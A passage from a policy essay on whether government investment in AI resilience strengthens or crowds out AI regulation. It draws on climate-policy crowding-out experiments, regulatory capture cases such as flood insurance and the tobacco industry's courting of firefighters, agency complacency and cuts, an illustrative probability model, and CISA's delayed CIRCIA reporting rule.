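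*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) takes almost the opposite view of what is practical, calling resilience measures "highly tractable" and proposals to slow AI development politically contentious. Both views could be accurate. Restriction takes fewer steps to deliver than resilience, but it has powerful opponents and resilience has few. This tempts politicians to announce a resilience programme, take the credit and drop a contested bill. If they then failed to deliver most of the programme, the public would lose the bill's limits and get little protection in return.

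Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that governments that don't invest heavily in resilience will be forced into extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. They mean this as an argument for resilience, but it also supports the fear that resilience will replace regulation. If failing to prepare pushes governments towards restriction, preparing well should remove some of that pressure. Someone who most wanted strict limits would then have a reason to oppose preparation, even though more people would be harmed in the meantime.

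The warning doesn't prove that success would have this effect. Preparation could still lead to limits in the ways the capacity view describes. To reduce demand for limits, preparation would also have to work against the particular risk people are worried about. Legislators in a country whose hospitals could withstand ransomware might lose interest in restricting models with strong cyber abilities but still worry about engineered pathogens or loss of control. We should therefore expect demand for limits to fall first where defences work best, which is also where limits would be least necessary.

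### Money, attention and alarm

The fear that preparation will replace regulation has a precedent in climate policy. Anthony Giddens wrote in *The Politics of Climate Change* (2009) that environmentalists had treated discussion of adaptation as taboo because they thought it would harm efforts to stop climate change.

Competition for money is probably the least serious reason to fear that preparation will displace regulation. A licensing office mostly needs salaries, while protecting hospitals and power grids means replacing equipment nationwide, so a government that can pay for that protection can also pay for the office. Skilled staff are a tighter constraint, because someone who spends a week securing a hospital can't spend it testing a frontier model.

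The evidence on public attention is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that worry about one AI risk needn't displace worry about another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments in which more than 10,000 participants in the US and the UK saw different portrayals of AI's risks. Even those who read dramatic warnings of catastrophe remained very concerned about present harms. But the experiments did not test whether resilience and regulation, as two responses to a worry, compete for a legislative committee's limited hearing time.

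Public alarm is harder to dismiss. Surveys consistently link it to support for regulation:

- *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulating it.
- *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of strong regulation, but the link disappeared once the analysis accounted for how risky people thought AI was. Trust in companies may therefore reduce support for strict rules mainly by making AI seem safer.

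If a resilience programme made AI seem safer, it could reduce support for regulation in the same way. It might also raise trust in government. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found that people who trusted the government were more supportive of both strong and soft regulation, but *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no such link. All of these findings are correlations, and some people may think AI is dangerous partly because they already distrust the industry and want it regulated.

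### Experiments where small steps reduced support for larger ones

In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) tested whether people are less likely to support a carbon tax when they can also choose a nudge, a policy that steers behaviour without forbidding anything. The nudge enrolled households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. Participants imagined they were policymakers and decided whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither.

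Later experiments changed the order instead, so that some participants decided on the nudge before considering the tax. These experiments also tested two pension policies. The nudge enrolled workers in a savings plan, and the stricter policy raised social security contributions.

| Participants | Stricter policy | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
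| 201 recruited online | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| 800 recruited online | Carbon tax | 72% | 63% |
| The same 800 | Carbon tax, with its costs to households stressed | 46% | 38% |
| 802 recruited online | Carbon tax, with its costs to households stressed | 45% | 26% |
| 1,208 recruited online | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| The same 1,208 | Higher social security contributions | 59% | 41% |
| 641 public policy graduates | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
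| The same 641 | Higher social security contributions | 64% | 54% |

Support fell every time, by 8 to 19 percentage points. Both falls in the 800-person experiment and the last one in the table were not statistically significant at the usual level. The graduates' results are the most useful for predicting what governments will do, because more than half of the graduates had worked in jobs involving public policy.

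Participants seem to have treated the climate nudge as a cheap solution to the same problem as the carbon tax, which made a painful tax feel unnecessary. They weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. In the 802-person experiment, support for the tax stayed at 44% among people who were also offered the pension nudge, and deciding on the tax first didn't reduce support for the climate nudge.

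In a final experiment, deciding on the nudge first reduced support for the tax from 70% to 60%. But support for the tax was 72% when the researchers explained how little the nudge would do for total emissions, and 73% when they explained that the revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes. The explanation about emissions left the nudge about as popular as before. A government could also explain the limits of its policy when it launches an AI resilience programme, by stating which harms the programme will not prevent.

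Seth Werfel found a related effect in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017). After the 2011 Fukushima disaster shut down most of Japan's nuclear power, a national campaign encouraged people to save electricity. About four years later, Werfel surveyed 12,000 people and asked half of them to tick off what they had done to save electricity during the campaign. Those people were about 13% less likely than the rest to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. They also rated energy and the environment as a lower national priority. In a further survey about recycling, the overall difference was not statistically significant, but people who thought recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax.

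Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, reports a similar result among 1,846 owners of small rural properties. Reading about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home lowered their support for climate policy in farming.

Other researchers, however, found in *Moderating spillover* that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under certain conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals rather than industry. This fits the carbon tax results, since participants were less put off by the tax when they heard it could reduce other taxes.

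### Experiments on adapting to climate change

Resilience to AI harm is more like adapting to climate change than like nudging people towards renewable electricity, because resilience and adaptation both deal with consequences without changing the cause. The nudge is an alternative to a carbon tax because both reduce emissions, whereas a sea wall only limits flood damage.

In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) compared two predictions. Under risk compensation, people who learn about adaptation relax and care less about cutting emissions. Under what they call risk salience, information about adaptation reminds people of the danger and makes them care more. Participants read a news article that presented an irrigation technology as a way to improve efficiency, reduce emissions or cope with drought.

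Political moderates who read the drought version rated climate change as a higher priority than moderates who read either of the other versions. They were also more supportive of subsidising the irrigation technology. A second experiment did not reproduce this result, and neither experiment found that adaptation reduced support for cutting emissions. The positive result is therefore weak, and support for an irrigation subsidy is not much evidence of support for binding limits.

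Later experiments support the same conclusion. In 2014 researchers gave 800 members of the British public short texts about either adapting to climate change or cutting emissions, and found no average difference in support for policies to cut emissions. People who began with little concern about the climate responded better to the adaptation text, while those already concerned responded better to the emissions text. *Climate Adaptation and Climate Mitigation Do Not Undermine Each Other* (Urban and colleagues, 2021) reports five experiments with 4,800 people in four countries. It found no sign that either goal reduced support for the other, and weak evidence that thinking about adaptation first helped.

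The most recent of these experiments, Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti's *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (2025), also examined behaviour. It surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers about cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil. One group watched a video that presented cover crops as a way to adapt to climate change, another watched one about reducing emissions, and a control group saw no video. The adaptation video significantly increased support for a national agreement to cut farming emissions, but the emissions video did not. Only 369 farmers answered every question used to measure this support. Neither video made farmers more likely to apply for the government's cover crop subsidy, and a change in stated support without a change in behaviour may have little political effect.

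### How far this carries over to AI

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they put people in different situations. Hagmann and colleagues offered participants an easier way to deal with the same problem, and Werfel reminded people of what they had already done. The adaptation researchers mostly told people about a danger and a way to live with it, without asking them to choose between that and cutting emissions.

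Resilience to AI harm works like climate adaptation, but legislators usually face the kind of choice Hagmann's participants faced with the nudge, between several proposals of which one is cheaper and upsets fewer people. A public campaign about AI-enabled fraud or offline backups probably won't reduce support for limits on developers, and might increase it. Resilience spending is more likely to weaken that support when a bill is under debate and its opponents offer a resilience fund in its place. Legislators who voted for last year's resilience budget are also in a similar position to Werfel's participants, who ticked off the energy-saving actions they already took.

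Preparation may weaken voters' support for AI regulation less than these studies suggest, because limits on AI developers affect industry first. A carbon tax raises the price of petrol and heating, but most households would not notice a delayed model launch. That could change if voters came to believe the delay was depriving them of jobs or better medical care.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether hearing about AI resilience lowers support for restricting AI developers. The nearest evidence is a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In that poll, 57% chose to ban a local data centre when the alternative was building it under no AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the alternative was building it with mandatory safeguards. A moderate option can therefore draw support away from a strict one. But the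 moderate option here was itself regulation, so the poll is better evidence that weaker regulation competes with stronger regulation than that resilience does.

Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by asking people to vote on mandatory testing of AI models, and randomly telling some of them beforehand that the government had funded defences for hospitals. A third group could vote on the two policies together. If support for mandatory testing fell only in the third group, the cause would be how politicians present the choice, not preparation itself.

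### What AI companies say

Companies can also reduce the demand for regulation by acting first. In experiments, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part. Malhotra explained in an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) that companies may do more than the law requires so that citizens, activists and politicians see no need for stricter rules.

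Near-universal participation is hard to achieve in most industries, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. The public may not object strongly to self-regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents preferred government regulation to self-regulation by companies by only about 3 points, compared with a 12-point preference for safety over innovation. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation.

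OpenAI is the clearest test of whether companies back resilience to avoid regulation. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it called for an "AI resilience ecosystem" modelled on cybersecurity's standards, monitoring and emergency response teams. It also argued that AI at roughly the level then available should face minimal additional regulation and should not be subject to 50 different sets of state rules. This fits Simons and colleagues' observation that technology companies use the word "resilience" in arguments against regulation. However, a company could sincerely hold both views. Kapoor and Narayanan, who have no model to sell, largely do.

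OpenAI has also asked for more support for CAISSI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, which was first called the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. That support would give the government more of the expertise that matters on the capacity view. But OpenAI has tried to substitute voluntary arrangements for legal duties. In August 2025, while California was considering a law on frontier models, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom proposing that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A voluntary agreement with the testing centre could then have satisfied a state legal requirement. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed the California bill the following month.

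In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies support resilience to escape regulation altogether.

The narrower claim that companies use resilience and voluntary testing to influence which rules they get remains plausible. OpenAI might prefer one national law to many state laws, particularly if the national law overrode them. It might favour requirements that it already meets and that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. Because so many voters were worried about AI in 2026, it might also have expected some kind of law and wanted to help write it. With any of these motives, it could still support mandatory testing while opposing a licensing system that could keep its products off the market.

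OpenAI's public statements can't show which motive the company has, but legislators don't need to know. They can fund the testing centre and the defences that companies ask for, and still refuse to exempt those companies from the law in return.

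## The case that agencies are captured, grow complacent or are cut

Supporters of the decay view accept much of the capacity view, including that a government can spend money on preparing for AI harm, hire good people and collect useful data. But they argue that by the time there is a chance to pass stronger regulation, capture, complacency or cuts may have left the agency unable to help.

### How an industry steers an agency

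Regulatory capture occurs when a public body is steered towards serving those it oversees or funds instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A few companies may each gain so much from a rule that they pay for lobbyists, while millions of customers each lose so little that hardly any find it worth their time to object. Stigler therefore expected industries to seek regulation, for example to keep out competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle added that an industry often does this alongside a respectable group that wants the same rule for moral reasons, as the R Street Institute explains in a review of the theory.

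An AI company that wanted licensing in order to shut out smaller rivals would fit Stigler's theory and would make restrictive AI regulation more likely. The decay view is more about what Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture, where an industry weakens the rules that apply to it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture must show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation does less good than it should but is still worth having.

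Threatened professions could also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies may all have incomes to protect from AI. Such capture would produce more regulation, but probably of how people use AI in those professions rather than of what developers may train.

An agency that prepares for AI harm is exposed to capture partly because it depends on companies for information. Suppose it needs to see a new model two months before release to warn hospitals about attacks the model could enable. If the law doesn't require the developer to provide access, an agency that publishes a harsh report on one model might not get to see the next. Officials can recognize this risk even if no company makes a threat. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over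 AI, describes the same problem at government AI safety institutes, which need close cooperation with leading companies to test frontier models. This creates a risk of capture and makes the institutes less keen on tougher enforcement.

Private evaluators are in a similar position. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), they typically work with a frontier developer when it opts in, or when it commissions and pays for the work. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators and give them privileges like those of employees. This should give the evaluators much better information, but they will still need the companies' invitation.

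Companies can also influence an agency through its officials' career prospects. AI companies pay far more than governments, so an official who tests a company's model this year may apply for a job there next year. The official might soften a report without meaning to. But a strict ban on such moves would put off many of the people an agency most needs to hire.

### Flood insurance and the people it pays

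The recipients of public money can also steer a programme. The US National Flood Insurance Program helps households recover from floods. It covers a property only if the local community agrees to enforce floodplain management standards, so this resilience programme did bring some regulation. But it also charged many owners much less than their risk justified, and by 2014 it had a deficit of $24 billion, as Canadian Underwriter reported in *U.S. President Obama to sign Homeowner Flood Insurance Affordability Act into law* (2014).

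Congress tried to fix this with the Biggert-Waters Act of July 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Efforts to Delay the Gradual Elimination of Flood Insurance Premium Subsidies* (2014), the Act gradually withdrew subsidised and "grandfathered" premiums from about 1.1 million policyholders, 19% of the total. (Grandfathering lets owners keep an old rate after new maps show a higher risk.) Heritage Action, a conservative campaign group, defended the reform in *KEY VOTE* (2014), arguing that taxpayers should not have to subsidise high-risk development in flood-prone areas. This resembles the worry about risk compensation, since cheap insurance makes it easier to build where floods are likely.

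The reform lasted less than two years. In January 2014 Congress blocked some of the increases through a spending bill, and in March it passed the Homeowner Flood Insurance Affordability Act. *Responding to Concerns About Affordability, Congress Pulls the Plug* (Strell, 2014) recounts that the first House version would only have delayed the increases, but the final law repealed or modified some of the reforms. The law restored grandfathering, capped most annual increases at 18%, and added a surcharge for all policyholders, which spread part of the cost across people who had never had a subsidy. Carrier Management (2014) reported that Senator Bill Nelson of Florida called for quick action to help policyholders facing "massive rate hikes", and that an association of insurance agents welcomed the House vote. Maxine Waters, one of the two members of Congress the 2012 Act was named after, also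 campaigned for relief.

PropertyCasualty360's *More Talk Little Action* (2014) notes that overwhelming majorities passed both the reform and its partial reversal. The first majority may be weak evidence of support, because Congress had put the reform in a large transport bill. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the Affordability Act is also weak evidence of capture, because some homeowners faced increases they could not pay and officials had not finished the affordability study the 2012 Act required. But the case shows that people who receive money from a resilience programme can organise quickly to defend it and may have no interest in reducing the underlying risk.

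AI could produce a similar group. Suppose a government pays for hospitals to use a frontier model that finds flaws in their software. Both the hospitals and the company selling the model would want new versions released as soon as possible. Hospitals might then oppose a rule that delayed releases for testing, even though they are among the main victims of AI-enabled attacks.

### How the tobacco industry courted firefighters

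US firefighters had good reason to want cigarettes that were less likely to start fires. Cigarettes were the leading cause of fatal fires and were linked to one in four fire deaths, according to *From strange bedfellows to natural allies* (Barbeau, Kelder and colleagues, 2005), a study of the campaign for federal legislation based on tobacco industry documents, archives and interviews. Firefighters also had experience, records of what started fires, and the public's trust, so a capacity theorist would expect them to advocate strongly for regulation.

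The industry set out to change this. In August 1982 the executive committee of the Tobacco Institute, its US trade association, approved a programme to support firefighters and fire safety, according to a memo from the Institute's president (Chilcote, 1982). The Institute later gave hundreds of local fire stations grants for fire education. SourceWatch's *Fire Service Program*, a wiki page that draws on a 1988 Institute budget, describes the real purpose as reducing the fire service's hostility to the industry and ending its calls for fire-safe cigarettes. The industry also promoted flame-retardant furniture, according to a newspaper investigation summarised by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Fire education and flame-retardant furniture are both resilience measures, and the industry used them to avoid changing its cigarettes.

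In 1987, a group that included government, public health, fire safety and industry representatives concluded that a fire-safe cigarette was technically and economically feasible. Gunja, Wayne and colleagues (2002), in *The case for fire safe cigarettes made through industry documents*, found that the industry had already made one and failed to market it. Yet the first rule requiring such cigarettes took effect only on 28 June 2004, in New York, as McGuire (2005), a veteran of the campaign, notes in *To burn or not to burn*. All 50 states eventually passed similar laws. Yau and Marshall (2014), in *Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths*, linked the laws to a 19% reduction in the death rate from home fires, so many people probably died because of the 17-year delay.

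The national fire organisations came round in the end. In 2006 the National Fire Protection Association began coordinating a coalition that called on tobacco companies to sell only fire-safe cigarettes. Several changes probably brought the fire service over:

- The money stopped. A 1998 legal settlement between the states and the main tobacco companies closed the Tobacco Institute.
- The same settlement made the industry's internal documents public, so firefighters could read what the grants had been for.
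- Federal research, which Congress had ordered in 1990, led to a standard test of whether a cigarette would ignite furniture. Legislators could now write a rule with a clear pass mark.
- Campaigners turned from Congress to the states, where a single success could show that the rule worked.

This explanation rests mostly on the order of events. It also simplifies the fire service, since some firefighters had wanted changes to cigarettes before the industry's campaign began. The grants can't explain the whole delay, because tobacco companies had plenty of influence in Congress without firefighters' help. Still, the pressure on firefighters' organisations changed much more than their expertise during this period, since they knew throughout that cigarettes started fires.

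### What researchers have found about AI

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of capture in AI policy. The researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024: two with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The researchers showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

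| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as promoting the idea that regulation means losing to China | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics, for example through funding | 10 |
| Managing information, mostly by withholding it | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

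Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that US AI policy had already been captured. A majority feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. These answers support the concern about corrosive capture more than Stigler's original theory. However, the interviewees were not a random sample, and the counts measure how often they mentioned a channel of influence after seeing it on a list, not how much influence it had.

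The former congressional staffer said that extra technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes "the most extreme" forms of regulation less likely, which is some evidence against the capacity view. This might be capture, since companies sometimes help to fund technical staff for legislators, or the experts might be right that some proposals would not work. Another interviewee expected companies to compete to hire whoever writes the first AI rules.

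Later studies have used larger collections of documents. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 patterns of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles published around four events, including the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the global AI summit in the UK. They found 249 instances. The most common involved either industry narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, or violations and contentious readings of existing law. But such a claim amounts to capture only if it changes policy. News coverage of tense negotiations is also likely to contain more of this conflict than routine policymaking does.

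*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower claim, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. The study examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for comment about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations supplied more research and legal sources. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know. This fits the earlier interviews, in which only one expert mentioned overloading officials with information. But the study counted citations, so it can't show which comments regulators acted on, and it did not cover private meetings.

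None of this research followed a resilience agency over time to see whether companies changed its advice. It shows that AI companies try hard to influence policy, and it gives some reason to doubt one method. Some of it also supports investing in resilience. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces capture partly to policymakers who know they lack expertise and turn to dominant technology companies for it. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical capacity in government as a defence against capture. An agency with its own experts and computing power would depend less on what companies told it, but it would also be a more valuable target for capture.

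### When readiness exists on paper

An agency, or the people who rely on it, can become complacent when they think the danger has been handled, and so make less effort or become less vigilant. This can happen without any lobbying, and it often begins with measures that are easier to improve than what they are supposed to measure. For example, an AI resilience agency could report every year that more hospitals had an incident plan and more officials had taken a course, without learning whether a hospital could keep treating patients while its computers were down.

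In public health, the 2019 Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent and respond to outbreaks. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, but found that no country was fully prepared. On 26 February 2020, President Trump held up the ranking at a press conference as evidence that the US was ready for Covid-19. Both countries later had very large numbers of deaths. The UK's official Covid inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government had planned mainly for influenza and so had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

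*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (Ledesma et al., 2023) adjusted for age and undercounted deaths, and found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. The United States, which ranked first, was a conspicuous exception. So an index can be informative across many countries and still mislead the government at the top. Exercises are a better check, since they can reveal failures that a list of plans will miss, but governments also have to act on the results. A British exercise in 2016 exposed serious gaps in pandemic planning, and ministers had not carried out many of its recommendations when Covid arrived.

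Public health officials describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which a disaster brings in money, the money runs down as memories fade, and the system is short of staff when the next disaster comes. Federal grants to help US states prepare for health emergencies fell from roughly $940 million in 2002, after the anthrax attacks, to about $675 million in 2019, before allowing for inflation. An AI resilience agency funded this way would have the fewest staff just before the next disaster, so its data and draft laws might be years out of date when a legislative window opened.

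### When findings make enemies

An agency that avoids capture and complacency can still lose its ability to help because its work threatens somebody powerful. In 1993 a study funded by the injury centre at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that keeping a gun at home was associated with nearly three times the odds of a homicide there. The National Rifle Association and its allies in Congress then tried to abolish the centre.

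They did not manage to abolish it, but in 1996 Congress took $2.6 million from the centre's budget, the amount it had spent on firearm injuries the year before, and redirected the money to brain injuries. Congress also adopted the Dickey Amendment, named after Representative Jay Dickey, which barred the centre from using its money "to advocate or promote gun control". The amendment did not forbid research, but officials couldn't be sure what would count as promotion, and a mistake might have led to the centre's closure, so they stopped funding nearly all work on guns. In 2012 Dickey himself called for the research to resume. Congress clarified in 2018 that the CDC could study gun violence, and its budget for 2020 provided $25 million for such research, shared between the CDC and the National Institutes of Health.

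The amendment's supporters argued that CDC officials had already taken a side on gun control and were using science to promote it. On the capacity view, official advocates are one of the main benefits of investing in resilience, but here the appearance of advocacy gave opponents their best argument for cutting the work. The injury centre's other research continued, which suggests that an agency's general popularity may protect the agency but not its most controversial function.

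A legislature could do the same to an AI agency with one sentence in a spending bill, such as a ban on promoting limits on AI models. Agencies also lose staff for reasons unrelated to their findings, such as a general drive to shrink government. Since 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), federal biosecurity offices and the US government's centre for testing AI models have all lost staff or influence, though not necessarily for the same reason.

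### Conditions that make failure less likely

These cases suggest six questions to ask about any new agency. The protections have drawbacks, and some make one kind of failure less likely but another more likely.

| Question | Arrangement that helps | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Taxes, or a levy that companies can't withhold | Legislators can cut funding from taxes every year |
| Can it compel data? | Yes, with penalties for refusal | Companies may share less informally |
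| Can it publish its findings? | Yes, without a company's or minister's approval | Findings can make enemies |
| Does a statute protect it? | A law sets its duties and its leaders' terms | A statute takes time to pass, and a spending bill can still stop the work |
| Must it also promote the industry? | No | It has fewer friends in business |
| Where do its staff go next? | Good public careers, and a waiting period before joining a company they tested | Recruitment is harder |

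Until 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split the two jobs after critics argued that promotion was undermining regulation. An AI agency told to make the country safer and help its AI companies win export markets would face the same conflict.

The CDC's injury centre would have done fairly well on this list, since taxpayers funded it, it could publish, and it had no duty to promote gun sales. But nothing protected its research from a hostile Congress, and its freedom to publish helped provoke Congress's attack. The fire organisations failed on the question of who pays. Flood insurance suggests also asking whom a programme pays, because recipients can have as much influence as funders. An agency that depends on companies' goodwill may well outlast one that can embarrass them, so survival alone is poor evidence that an agency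 is still useful to the public.

### Adding failure to the worked example

The invented numbers from earlier can show how likely these failures must be before investment stops helping regulation. The chance of a workable rule was 9% without investment and 15% with investment that went to plan.

| What happens to the agency | Window opens | Law passes | State can enforce it | Workable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
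| It works as hoped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Politicians cut it before the window opens | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| It grows complacent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Industry captures it | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The captured agency tells legislators that a binding rule is unnecessary, which halves the chance of passage, and it enforces any rule less well than it could. If *p* is the probability of capture and nothing else goes wrong, the chance of a workable rule is 0.05*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*), or 0.15 − 0.10*p*. The chance without investment is 0.09, so investment makes a workable rule less likely only if capture is more than 60% likely.

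That threshold depends on how bad capture is. If capture were weak, in Carpenter and Moss's sense, and left an 8% chance of a workable rule, the threshold would rise to about 86%. Complacency alone would have to be more than 80% likely. Cuts return the state to where it started, so in this model they waste money without making regulation less likely than if nobody had invested. The model may understate the harm from cuts, since officials elsewhere may see them and become more cautious, as those at the CDC did.

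Suppose an agency has a 30% chance of being captured, a 20% chance of growing complacent, a 20% chance of being cut, and a 30% chance of working as hoped. The chance of a workable rule is then 9.3%, slightly higher than without the investment. Someone can therefore expect most such agencies to fail and still think that building them helps a little. This calculation excludes the protection that resilience spending gives hospitals and power stations, which may justify the money even if no law follows.

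### What divides the three positions

Much of the disagreement is about whether agencies that begin by advising and responding usually gain the power to compel companies. If they do, the capacity view is strong, because that power also makes them less dependent on goodwill. If cooperation with them remains voluntary for decades, their expertise may improve their advice without ever supporting a binding rule.

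People also disagree about which advocates the funding creates. Funding for preparation can help victims of AI harm organise, and they might support limits on developers. It can also create contractors and subsidised users who prefer the risk to continue as long as someone pays for protection.

Cybersecurity and biodefence offer decades of evidence on both points, but it may not apply to AI. Few companies build frontier models, they hold most of the relevant information, and governments want them to succeed. The older agencies also had years to recover from mistakes. The fire service took about two decades to change its position on cigarettes, and the CDC's gun research took more than two decades to recover. If the most important decisions about AI fall within the next few years, an agency may recover too late to affect them.

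## Whether cybersecurity agencies gained power to compel

For more than twenty years, governments have funded cybersecurity agencies that began by advising and responding to incidents. Binding laws have followed in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. But the agencies often played only a small part in getting them passed, and most of the new powers apply to the organisations that the agencies protect.

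### CISA's first four years

Congress created CISA in November 2018 by reorganising part of the Department of Homeland Security. The agency warns companies about threats, scans their networks for weaknesses if they ask, and helps victims after an attack. CISA could order civilian federal agencies to fix flaws in their own systems, but it had no general authority over private companies, so a power company could ignore its warnings and offers of help. It did inherit a programme of security rules for high-risk chemical plants, but lost it in July 2023, when Congress let the legal authority expire.

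CISA gained its first new power over companies much as the capacity view predicts. Its everyday work exposed a gap in its powers, and its officials asked Congress to fill it. Its internet scans sometimes found a vulnerable control system, perhaps at a small utility, but revealed only an IP address. The internet provider knew which customer used the address but could not lawfully tell CISA. In 2019, more than a year before major attacks made the subject urgent, CISA asked for the power to demand the customer's name so that it could send a warning. Congress granted this in a defence act that became law in January 2021. The power is very limited, since it only lets CISA find out whom to warn, and the owner can still ignore the warning.

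The larger step was the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, usually called CIRCIA, which became law on 15 March 2022.

### What the reporting law requires

CIRCIA requires an organisation to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The organisation must also preserve relevant data and send updates. *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents*, a section of the U.S. Code, bars CISA from requiring an incident report sooner than 72 hours.

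Congress left CISA to decide which organisations would have to report. CISA's draft rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would cover 316,244 organisations. CISA expected them to file 210,525 reports by 2033, fewer than one each. It estimated the total cost at $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion, or about $4,400 per organisation over that period.

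If CISA suspects that an organisation has hidden an incident, it must first ask the organisation about it, and can issue a subpoena if it has no adequate answer after 72 hours. If the organisation ignores the subpoena, CISA can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue, and a court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Emil Sayegh, who runs the security company CyberSheath, told Infosecurity Magazine (2026) that the law would make CISA "a meaningful enforcement authority". But the process is slow, the law sets no fine for failing to report, and only CISA's director can issue the subpoena. State and local governments are exempt from this enforcement, so CISA could not subpoena a city-run water utility.

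Congress also limited what officials can do with the reports. Under the U.S. Code, no government may use a report to regulate the organisation that filed it, unless that government accepts reports to CISA as meeting its own reporting rules. An organisation that waits for a subpoena has less protection, because CISA can pass the organisation's answers to a regulator or prosecutor. The reports may still inform new regulations on the security of information systems. The capacity view depends on data informing regulation in this way, although the rules here concern protecting computers, not who may build a dangerous tool.

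### Four years without a rule

The duties take effect only on dates that CISA sets in a final rule, and CISA has repeatedly missed its deadlines.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | CIRCIA became law |
| April 2024 | CISA published the draft rule |
| October 2025 | CISA missed the legal deadline for the final rule |
| May 2026 | CISA missed a target it had set itself |
| June 2026 | More than 1,200 people took part in four days of public meetings |
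| September 2026 | CISA missed a second target |
| 1 October 2026 | CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review |

The rule was still under review and unpublished on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news site. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gave early 2027 as the expected effective date. Until the rule takes effect, CISA can only encourage most organisations outside the federal government to report incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Separate rules already require some of them to report, including major pipeline operators and operators of the high-voltage power grid. But hospitals still report to CISA voluntarily, more than four and a half years after Congress voted for mandatory reporting across all critical infrastructure.

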